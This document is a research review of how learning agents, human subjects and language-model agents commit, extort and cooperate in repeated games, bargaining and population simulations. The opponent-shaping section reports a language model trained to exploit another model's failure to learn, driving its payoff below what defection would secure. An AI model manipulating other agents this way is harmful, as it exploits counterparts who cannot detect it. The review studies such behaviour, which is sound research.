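They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt. It earned about 1.25 per round when trained with the standard algorithm A2C, and about 0.9 with a new one, PPI, which predicts how the game will continue. Mutual cooperation gives 1 per round, so the PPI extorter earned less than it would have by cooperating, though still more than its opponent.

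Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each got the other to cooperate more during games, and their parameter updates reinforced this. The PPI agents ended up cooperating. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

In the main experiment, Weis and colleagues combined these stages into a single training run. Agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against random programs, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

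Cooperation depended on both the variety of opponents and uncertainty about who they were. The agents ended up in mutual defection when the researchers either removed the random programs or told the agents whom they were facing. An agent with this information can presumably adapt to the programs but refuse to adapt to other learners, so those learners can't influence it. Recognizing opponents therefore undermined cooperation here, unlike in the secret handshake.

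### Language models as learners

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can influence what another learns. Both agents were copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and chose actions by producing a single letter. The naive learner updated its parameters after every game of 20 rounds. The "shaper" played five games in a row against the same learner, saw a running count of the outcomes, and updated its parameters only after the fifth game, to maximise its total payoff over all five. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

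| Game and payoffs | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 if only one defects | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken: 2 each for swerving, −5 each for going straight, 3 and 1 if only one goes straight | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies: winner gets 1, loser gets −1 | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
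| Stag hunt: 4 each for stag, 1 each for hare, 3 for a lone hare hunter and 0 for a lone stag hunter | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent got 0.10 although it could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. With these payoffs, extortion in Press and Dyson's sense can't push an opponent below 1, and the extorter gets less than 3.67. The shaper instead exploited the opponent's failure to learn. It cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of the rest. By that time, the opponent had probably almost stopped trying defection, so it had little chance to discover that defecting gave a higher payoff. A learner that experimented more might have discovered this.

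The shaper's advantage in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken may come partly from slow learning, as in the Red King effect, rather than entirely from its training objective. Its learning rate in those games was a tenth of its opponent's. Slow learning would not explain its advantage in matching pennies, where it had the higher learning rate.

Chance also matters in Chicken. In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners extra information about the current game. The informed learner's payoff averaged 2.60, and the other's averaged 1.38. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the second learner's actions, the informed learner got 1 and the other got 3 in every run. The new letters had changed how often the second learner swerved at the start.

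Whether shaping harms the opponent depends on the shaper's payoffs. In the stag hunt, two naive learners usually settled on hare, but a shaper led its opponent to stag in every run, and both earned nearly 4. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate, earning 5.88 while the opponent earned 2.86. All these experiments had only one shaper, so they do not show what happens when two language models try to lead each other.

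### Why two leaders cooperate in one game and collide in another

Hutter compared the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken using payoffs that differ only when both agents are aggressive. In both games, each agent gets 30 if both cooperate (or swerve), while a lone aggressor gets 40 and its victim 0. Mutual aggression gives 10 each in the prisoner's dilemma and −30 each in Chicken. The agents play single rounds, but each can usually predict the other's action and respond to it. They use LOLA or SOS, and their users can choose how large a learning step each agent expects its opponent to take.

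In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents did well when they expected their opponent's learning steps to be three times as large as they really were. Two such agents earned 29.8 each, almost the full 30. In Chicken, the same setting was the best or nearly the best against every LOLA opponent tested, but when both agents used it, they averaged only 21. That is about what two naive learners average when one always gives way to the other. Users who each picked the best setting for themselves would therefore lose much of the benefit of mutual swerving. A simplified calculation of the opponent's response could make the outcome even worse. With this calculation and a large enough expected step, LOLA agents and SOS agents alike tended to go straight, because each agent expected the other to swerve.

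The difference comes from what an agent can gain by sticking to one action. The best reply to an agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, whereas the best reply to one that never swerves in Chicken is to swerve. To lead a competent learner in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent therefore has to reward it for cooperating by sometimes cooperating itself. If both agents do this and keep learning, each has a reason to cooperate more. In Chicken, an agent can lead by refusing to swerve, but if both agents refuse, they crash. The tandem and quantity games work like Chicken, since pedalling harder or producing more makes the other agent do less. In the stag hunt, the best reply to stag is stag, so an agent can lead by choosing stag, which is also best for both.

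In Chicken, mutual swerving was the most likely outcome with the full version of LOLA for some intermediate step sizes, and it was more common in repeated games than in single rounds.

### Learning who should lead

If the danger comes from having two leaders, agents could learn to take different roles. Loftin and colleagues designed a leader that does not need to know the follower's payoffs. It changes its strategy slightly, holds the new strategy long enough for the follower to adapt, and then uses its own payoff to decide which way to move next. In simulations of the quantity game, this leader and an ordinary learner reached the profits of 300 and 150 described earlier.

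Loftin and colleagues also propose a way for two such agents to settle which one leads and which follows. Each agent chooses to lead or follow with some probability, keeps that role for a set period, and then adjusts the probability according to its average payoff. They did not test this procedure in simulations, and they leave open which games the roles would settle in.

Whether agents learn different roles depends on what happens when both lead. If both firms in the quantity game kept producing 24.5 and earned nothing, choosing a role would be another commit-or-yield game. Two firms that played each other repeatedly could then learn that one should lead and the other follow.

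But two of these leaders would probably both drift towards a quantity of 16.3 and earn 267. They would keep their quantities fixed over the same periods, so neither would see the other respond to its changes, and each would adjust like an ordinary learner. Leading would therefore earn a firm more than following, whatever the other firm did, so both would choose to lead, and neither would be harmed.

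Even when one firm becomes the leader and the other the follower, the result is inefficient for them. Together they earn 450, compared with 534 for two ordinary learners. Their customers benefit because the price falls from 17.3 to 13.25.

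## Laboratory experiments with people who can commit

In models of committed demands, agents commit to demanding as much as they can get, and their opponents give way whenever they gain more by doing so than by refusing. Economists have tested both assumptions by giving laboratory subjects the power to commit and paying them according to the deals they reach.

### Dividing 12 euros

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over 12 euros. The proposer offered the responder a whole number of euros, and the responder set a minimum without seeing the offer. If the offer was below the minimum, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner in each.

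A third of the students played this ordinary ultimatum game. Another third played a version in which the responder first announced a binding minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. The responder could raise this minimum afterwards but not lower it. The remaining students played a version in which both sides announced binding minimums at the same time.

If people care only about money, responders who can't commit will accept anything, so proposers keep the whole 12. Responders who can commit should demand 10, because the proposer gets 2 even without a deal. When both can commit, many pairs of minimums that add up to 12 are equilibria. But a proposer has no reason to commit, since it is safer to wait and offer exactly the responder's minimum. Chlaß and Miettinen therefore predict that responders will get 10 here too, and that every pair will reach a deal in every version.

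| Who can commit | Predicted split (proposer, responder) | Typical behaviour in late rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 12, 0 | About 80% of proposers try to keep 7 or more |
| Responder only | 2, 10 | About 80% of responders commit to 5 or 6 |
| Both | 2, 10 | Almost everyone in both roles commits to 5 or 6 |

No responder committed to 10. Responders asked for about a third of a euro less when proposers could also commit, presumably to avoid a clash.

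Surprisingly, nearly all pairs reached a deal in the late rounds when commitment was possible. Compared with the ultimatum game, agreement was 21 percentage points more common when only responders could commit and 26 points more common when both players could. This implies that roughly a quarter of ultimatum pairs were still failing to agree after 15 rounds of practice.

Theory predicted that commitment would move money from proposers to responders without affecting efficiency. Instead, responders' average payoff in the last round rose from about 3.6 euros to about 6, while proposers earned about 6 in every version. The responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. (The paper's conclusion states that responders out-earned proposers when only responders could commit, but its own test finds no difference.)

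The benefit seems to have taken time to appear, although Chlaß and Miettinen write that agreement was already more likely at the outset. Their estimated trends, projected back to the first round, show almost no advantage when only responders could commit and a small disadvantage when both could.

### Why people stopped at half

Chlaß and Miettinen first consider dislike of unequal outcomes, which would explain why responders didn't demand 10. They argue that it cannot explain why responders stopped at 6 when proposers in the ultimatum game kept about 7.2 on average, because the two roles have nearly mirror-image incentives. They also consider random error, in which people make cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. This fits the behaviour of responders but not that of proposers who committed when waiting would have been safer.

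Reciprocity does better. In the paper's model, a player becomes spiteful if the other's move leaves no chance of getting at least 6 euros. Suppose a spiteful player would pay up to two thirds of a euro to take one euro from the other. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer of 4 loses 4 and reduces the proposer's payoff from 8 to 2. The responder would pay up to 4 to take those 6 euros, so is just willing to accept the offer. If the responder instead commits to a minimum of 7, a proposer who refuses loses only 3 and takes 7 from the responder. The proposer would pay up to 4.67 to do that, and so refuses. The same amount of spite therefore supports a split of 8 and 4 in the ultimatum game and an equal split when the responder commits.

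The last explanation is that people want both sides to have similar freedom of choice. An ultimatum proposer can choose among many divisions, while the responder can only accept or reject one. A responder's commitment narrows the proposer's options, so both may have less to resent. Students filled in a questionnaire after the bargaining. Responders who gave more weight to arguments about equal rights had set higher minimums in the ultimatum game, but this correlation disappeared when responders could commit. This fits the explanation, though a correlation with one of several questionnaire scores is fairly weak evidence.

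Since a proposer has an impasse payoff of 2 euros, a deal creates only 10 euros of gains. A responder who commits to 6 takes 6 of those 10, whereas a proposer who keeps 7.2 takes 5.2. By that measure, committed responders were slightly more demanding than ultimatum proposers, although they asked for less money. Efficiency may also have risen partly because a proposer who has seen a binding minimum knows which offers will fail, while an ultimatum proposer has to guess.

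### Weaker and less direct commitments

Participants in Jena could not back out of a commitment. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. A responder who announces a minimum of 6 with a penalty of 2 would still gain 1 by accepting an offer of 3. With a penalty of 6, the responder would lose money by accepting any offer below the minimum, so the threat to reject such offers is credible.

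Proposers were more likely to give in to credible threats, yet fewer than 40% of responders made them. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary of the 2024 version, telling responders the proposer's own minimum made no difference to their commitments. This suggests that the other responders weren't holding back to leave room for a deal with a stubborn proposer. In Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment, responders did become more cautious when proposers could commit. These responders had up to 16 rounds in which to experience clashes, which may have taught them more than being told the proposer's minimum would have.

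*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) studied commitment through a hired negotiator, or delegate. The responder wrote a contract that set the delegate's pay for each possible result, and the proposer could read the contract. In theory, the responder should pay the delegate only for securing the largest possible share. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) reports that no responder did so. Even so, delegates raised the responders' share of the money from 39.2% to 48.8%, and the proposers' share fell from 49.2% to 39.4%.

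Those shares add up to about 88% with or without a delegate, so here commitment changed how the money was divided without improving efficiency. This need not conflict with the Jena result, because Fershtman and Gneezy's participants played only once, and in Jena the gain in efficiency came with practice.

When proposers could not see the contract, hiring a delegate reduced the responder's share, because proposers expected the delegate to accept less. Proposers gained from having a delegate, even though they could already make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. According to Poulsen, this was probably because a responder who refused would also have left the delegate with nothing.

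Firm owners were more reluctant to use this kind of commitment. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, a Cournot experiment from 2000, owners could pay their managers a bonus for sales. In theory, the bonus makes a manager produce more and a rival produce less, much as understating costs to a learning agent does. Owners rarely offered it, and they were right not to, because managers with different contracts did not respond to each other as the theory predicts.

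Poulsen's own experiment resembles the blindfold in Chicken. Two people played the Nash demand game for 100 points, making their demands one after the other. Before the first demand, the second player could visibly commit to not looking at it, and this commitment removes the first player's advantage from moving first.

More than 60% of second players chose to look at first, but fewer than 15% did by the end of 15 rounds. Those who refused to look averaged 46.3 points, and those who looked averaged 31.2. Pairs collected 92.4% of the available points when the second player refused to look and 77.1% when the second player looked. In another version, the first player couldn't see whether the second had committed to not looking. Second players who refused to look averaged only 21.4 points in that version, and most chose to look. People can evidently learn to use a commitment that seems counterintuitive,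 but they need time and visible results.

Commitment might still be wasteful when each side is uncertain about the other. In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a model in which one-sided commitment makes agreement less likely because each party knows only its own costs. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for people who were not simply maximising their own payoff.

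Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's theory of reputation by introducing bargainers who never changed their demands. Other participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts. Stubborn demands can therefore spread among people who think ahead, before anyone has seen which demands earn most.

### How people respond to extortion

An extorter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma makes full cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program.

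Two of the programs were extorters, a stronger one with an extortion factor of 3, as in the earlier example, and a milder one with a factor of 1.5. The two generous programs rewarded cooperation about equally well but let the student earn more than the program whenever cooperation was incomplete.

| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
| --- | --- |
| Strong extortion | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 cents |
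| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents |

The extorters earned more than their partners, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extorters and 68% of rounds with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those who faced an extorter never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 who faced a generous program.

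Against the strong extorter, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that students had failed to work out the best reply, since the generous programs were just as complicated and students learned to cooperate with those. More than half of all participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their choices.

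The earlier finding that a computer earned more by extortion than by generosity came from longer games against people who knew they were playing a computer. Either difference could explain why those people gave in. People may resent a machine less, and a longer game gives them more time to discover how much they lose by refusing.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion between people worked only in games where it can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

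Having power over their partners also helps players extort them. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have their partners replaced. Among these players, those who behaved like extorters earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extorters' partners earned 16.1. The players chose whether to extort, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap in their earnings.

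Rewards for winning can keep extortion going even when it wastes money. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players could earn a 10-euro bonus for doing better than their partner. Partners punished extorters by defecting, and the extorters earned less from the game itself than generous players did in a version without the bonus. The extorters still refused to become more cooperative, because the bonus more than made up for the loss. Rules that lead agents to copy whoever is ahead, regardless of how much anyone earns, may create a similar incentive.

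### What would happen if winners were copied

The people in these experiments arrived with ideas of fairness, and low earners were not replaced by copies of higher earners. Both facts probably protected the participants. In Hilbe's experiment, students who refused to cooperate with the strong extorter earned less than those who gave in. If students had copied the most successful people in their position, refusal would have become rarer.

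Extortion would then have become more profitable. The strong extorter earned 2.9 cents more for every additional 10 percentage points of cooperation, so it needed only about 16 points more to catch up with the generous programs, if their earnings stayed the same. But if users had been copying the most successful programs in the meantime, generosity would have spread first. The result could depend on which side adapts faster, as in the Red King effect.

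Sixteen rounds are also too few to tell whether an equal split would last. In Jena, when only responders could commit, their demands rose by about 0.011 euros per round. At that pace, demands would take about 90 rounds to rise by one euro. The rise might soon have stopped, but proposers were partly learning to give in to higher demands, which would encourage responders to keep raising them. Pricing programs can play that many rounds quickly, and a program that learns only from profit would not refuse a high demand out of resentment.

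These experiments are therefore better evidence about people who deal with committed agents than about agents that learn from each other. They also offer some evidence on how people choose agents to act for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, several groups had to reach a shared target, and each elected someone to decide its contribution. Voters favoured representatives who put their own group first despite the risk to everyone. The paper's explanation is that voters wanted someone steadfast who would get the other groups to make up for what their own group held back.

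## Language model populations whose successful settings are copied

People in laboratory experiments keep their ideas of fairness even when this loses them money. Language model agents are easier to change because a user whose agent does badly can copy the instructions of one that does well. Several studies have simulated this copying. Most concern the spread of selfishness, and only one includes agents that make commitments.

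### Free-riding among 512 users

In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, 512 users copy each other's choice of model and instruction while their agents play one of three games. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and agents see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, each agent keeps 1 unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally.
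- In the collective risk game, each agent again keeps or gives up 1 unit. Everyone receives 2 if at least half the group gives.
- In the common pool game, each agent takes a small or a large share of a stock that grows back, such as a forest. A full stock recovers completely if everyone takes the small share. If everyone takes the large share, nothing remains to grow back.

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half the requests were for Collective strategies, using words such as "altruistic", and half were for Selfish ones, using words such as "opportunistic". This produced 512 programs for each combination of game, model and instruction. The programs then played the games without further input from the models.

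In each generation, users play four games in random groups. Each may then copy one other user under the Fermi rule. A user who switches gets a random program from the matching set, and rare mutations bring back models and instructions that have died out. The table gives averages from the end of 2,000 generations. Efficiency is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest), and b is the strength of selection.

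| Game | Group size | Collective users, b = 1 | Efficiency, b = 0.25 | Efficiency, b = 1 | Efficiency, b = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 24% | 15% | 8% |

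Groups of 64 do much worse than groups of four in every game and at every strength of selection. The 23% in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% scored by a group in which nobody ever gives. Such a group scores above zero because the lowest possible total comes when 31 agents give, one too few for their contributions to achieve anything.

With b = 1, users who give GPT-5.4 Mini a Selfish instruction make up 65% of the population in the large public goods groups and 80% in the large collective risk groups. Its most typical Selfish program for the public goods game defects in the first round, and defects for the rest of the game once fewer than half of the others have cooperated in two consecutive rounds. A group running only this program therefore never starts to cooperate.

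However, the instruction does not always predict the behaviour. In common pool groups of four, the share of Collective users falls from 61% to 12% as selection gets stronger, yet efficiency rises. Gemini's Selfish programs take over, and they maintain the stock well in small groups. In groups of 64, even Gemini's Collective programs reach only about 50% efficiency when they play only each other.

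All three are small models, and Willis and colleagues ran them at low reasoning effort to control costs. Stronger models might write different strategies. The programs also have no way to communicate, build a reputation or exclude a free-rider, and any of these might help large groups.

### Why large groups do worse

In the public goods game, an agent that keeps its unit loses only its share of the doubled contribution, which is 2/n in a group of n. It therefore gains 0.5 per round by free-riding in a group of four, and 0.97 in a group of 64. In both groups, everyone earns twice as much if all contribute as if nobody does.

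The common pool game shows a similar difference between small and large groups. If everyone else always takes the small share, an agent in a group of four that always takes the large share earns only 15% more over 20 rounds than it would by taking the small share, because it noticeably reduces its own future harvests. In a group of 64, it earns 97% more.

Agents in small groups also have more influence on each other. Many Collective programs cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round. One agent's choice changes the cooperation rate that a partner sees among the others by 33 percentage points in a group of four, but by less than two in a group of 64. A defector may therefore lose its partners' cooperation in a small group, but is unlikely to in a large one.

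Willis and colleagues offer a different explanation, group selection, in which some small groups happen to consist entirely of Collective agents and may earn enough to be widely copied. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four is entirely Collective, whereas a group of 64 almost never is. But chance groupings should matter less when users play more games before copying, and raising the number of games from four to 16 hardly changed the results. Since Collective and Selfish users also meet the same mix of partners on average, Collective users can make up for what they give away only if their cooperation changes what their partners do. Influence therefore probably explains more than group selection does.

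### Two players who can retaliate

An earlier study found much more cooperation. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Aggressive, Cooperative and Neutral strategies for a two-player prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The strategies competed in populations of 12 under the Moran process until only one kind was left. When the population started with four agents of each kind, Aggressive won between 4% and 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt style, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

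Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. From the same balanced start, Aggressive won between 2% and 27% of runs. Cooperative won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and Neutral, whose strategies mostly behave like Cooperative ones, won most often in the other two. The hardest test started with eight Aggressive agents out of 12 and reversed each move with 10% probability. Aggressive then won between 52% and 77% of runs, but it exceeded its starting share of 67% in only three of the 12 combinations. Random errors help aggression, perhaps because they make deliberate defection harder to recognise.

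The payoffs from GPT-4o's simplest prompt show why aggression has trouble spreading. Each entry in the table is the average payoff per round for the strategy on the left.

| Own strategy | Against Aggressive | Against Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

An Aggressive strategy earns 2.09 against a Cooperative opponent, which earns 1.55. But Cooperative strategies earn 3.00 from each other, so a rare aggressor among them earns less than they do. Rare cooperators in an Aggressive population also earn less than the incumbents, with 1.55 from each incumbent compared with the 1.81 that incumbents earn from each other, so the Aggressive state is a case of lock-in. When eight of the 12 agents are Aggressive and the others are evenly split between Cooperative and Neutral, all three kinds average about 1.94. Aggressive won 66% of runs that began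 with this mix, almost exactly its initial share of the population.

Better strategy writing can make aggression more viable. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticise and revise its own strategies, the Aggressive strategies' average payoff rose from 61% to 91% of what the Cooperative ones earned. In the earlier study, Willis and colleagues attribute a similar improvement to the Aggressive strategies cooperating more readily.

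The 512-user study kept the copying rule and population size the same and still found a large difference between groups of four and groups of 64, so neither factor can fully explain the conflict with that study. GPT-5.4 Mini also appears in both studies. With the simplest prompt, its Aggressive strategies won only 2% of balanced two-player runs, yet its Selfish programs took over the large public goods and collective risk groups.

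The number of agents in each interaction probably matters most. In a two-player game, an agent can punish a defector by defecting in return, without hurting anyone else. In a large anonymous group, it can only stop cooperating with everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. The gap may also be larger because the two-player games were 50 times longer, which gave agents more time to recover from early defection, and because the instructions asked for aggression instead of selfishness.

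### When the copies themselves are biased

A population of language model agents can also change because of how the model rewrites the strategies it copies. This problem arose in an early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Its 12 agents took turns giving away part of their resources, and the recipient got double the amount given. After each game, the richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

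Over ten generations, average resources rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably among those using Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. All three models are now old. Even with Claude, cooperation grew only in the three runs where first-generation donations averaged at least 50%, and failed in the two where they averaged 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that Claude tended to make strategies more generous when it rewrote them, regardless of which agents had survived.

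Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a control for this problem in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

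A wrong answer cost 500 units in one market, and each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost 1 unit in the other. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts ever learned these rules or received any feedback. At first, the average agent lost a little over 200 units per round in either market. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second.

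| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral control | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, selection for short answers reduced accuracy even though nobody rewarded errors. Agents that write out their working are more often right, but they use more tokens. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from the same original prompt.

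The neutral control had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two random agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose, but the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If rewriting has a bias, it seems to favour longer and more accurate answers, so it cannot explain why accuracy fell when tokens cost money. Final accuracy was also significantly lower in that market than in the control.

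Token use rose when errors cost money, but the increase was not significantly different from the control's, so rewriting alone might have caused it. Accuracy in that market did rise more than in the control, reaching 94% in the final round compared with 67%.

This collapse depended on buyers paying for wrong answers. If they had checked the arithmetic, selection would have favoured different settings. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, so it shows how selection can damage a trait that nobody pays for, but not how often this happens.

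### Selfishness and commitment

A selfish agent can gain even if nobody notices its behaviour, but a committed agent needs others to notice its commitment and give way. Copying successful settings can therefore spread selfishness in populations where commitment would achieve nothing, so evidence that one has spread is not evidence about the other.

Neither the 512-user study nor the Pilgrim study directly tests whether commitments spread. In the large groups of the 512-user study, free-riders gain by keeping what they would have contributed, whatever the others do. Pilgrim's agents do not interact with each other. A prompt that forbids showing any working removes options, but no other agent sees the prompt or adjusts to it.

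The two-player studies come closer, because each strategy is a fixed program and its opponent can react to it. An Aggressive program might win concessions, as an extorter does, but in every error-free combination of model and prompt in both studies, Aggressive strategies earned less on average against Cooperative ones than Cooperative ones earned against each other. In the commit-or-yield game, by contrast, a committed agent gets 5 against a yielder, while two yielders get 3 each.

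Commitment is at a disadvantage in these experiments because refusing to give way in the prisoner's dilemma gains nothing against a competent opponent, and because the Cooperative strategies mostly resemble tit-for-tat, which retaliates. The results may therefore be weak evidence about games such as Chicken or the Nash demand game, where giving way can be the best reply.

### Agents that never change their word

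Of these experiments, only the one in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) includes agents that are committed in the full sense. It repeatedly paired language model agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last few meetings but were not told in the prompt that they belonged to a larger population.

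Populations of 24 agents settled on a common name, usually within about 15 rounds. When the only names were Q and M, agents with no memory showed no significant preference between them. Yet populations settled on M in all 40 runs with each of two Llama models, in 36 of 40 with a third, and in 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bias appeared only once agents had some experience. For example, after mixed results, agents using Llama 3.1 were more likely to settle on M than on Q.

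Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one name and added committed agents, which always used the other. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to make the rest switch.

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
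| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Earlier experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. With Llama 3.1, agreement on Q collapsed without any committed agents, even though no single agent could gain by abandoning Q. So a convention that is stable in theory may be unstable among agents that do not always make the best reply. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they come from ten runs per condition (three for Llama 3) and depend partly on how long the researchers waited.

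In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models treated the game as having a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first successful name, the population would never have agreed. Barrie and Törnberg's objection makes the agreement less surprising, but general knowledge of coordination games would not explain why one arbitrary letter is much harder to overturn than another.

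Population size affects which convention a population adopts. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated much larger populations using choice probabilities extracted from the models. Small populations may settle on either of two words by chance. Above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement chooses the same word, sometimes the one that agents without memory tend to avoid. This threshold ranges from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Both words earn the same reward in these games, so neither convention is worse. If one word earned a smaller reward, a large population might still settle on it every time.

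The naming experiment is direct evidence of what committed agents can do to a population of language models, but it does not test whether copying would produce such agents, because the researchers put them there and kept them there. When five of 24 agents are committed and the rest have not yet adjusted, a committed agent loses about 24 points per meeting on average, while the others gain about 67. If agents copied the more successful agents at that stage, commitment would disappear. If the committed agents convert the rest, everyone earns 100 per meeting, the same as before they arrived, so the others still have no reason to copy them.

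## Language model agents that negotiate, sign contracts or reveal their code

In the naming experiment, the researchers decided which agents would be committed. In other experiments, language model agents or the users who configure them make the commitments, by announcing how patient they are, signing a binding contract, or publishing the program that will act for them. Few of these experiments let successful settings spread by copying, but some report what each kind of agent earns against the others, which helps to show which settings would spread.

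### Bargaining over a supply contract

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language model agents. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate the number of units and the total price. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each round of delay multiplies an agent's profit by that agent's discount factor, which is 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. Both agents know both factors.

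In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time, and before discounting they achieved 95% of the highest possible joint profit. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for fully rational bargainers. After discounting, they kept 66% of the highest possible profit, while rational bargainers would keep 96%. The most capable models were the slowest. The least capable were faster, but 19% of their negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side.

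When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A high buyer share means that the same model did badly as the seller, so it does not show that the model bargains well. Liang and Xu therefore also paired the providers' top models with each other. The table averages each model's share of the profit over both roles, which is 50% for a model paired with its own copy.

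| Own model | Against Gemini-3-Pro | Against GPT-5.2 | Against Qwen3-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 50% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Max | 41% | 46% | 50% |

Gemini-3-Pro gets the largest share against every opponent. If users buy as often as they sell, delay carries no penalty, and users tend to copy those who earn more, its use would spread without lowering joint profits much.

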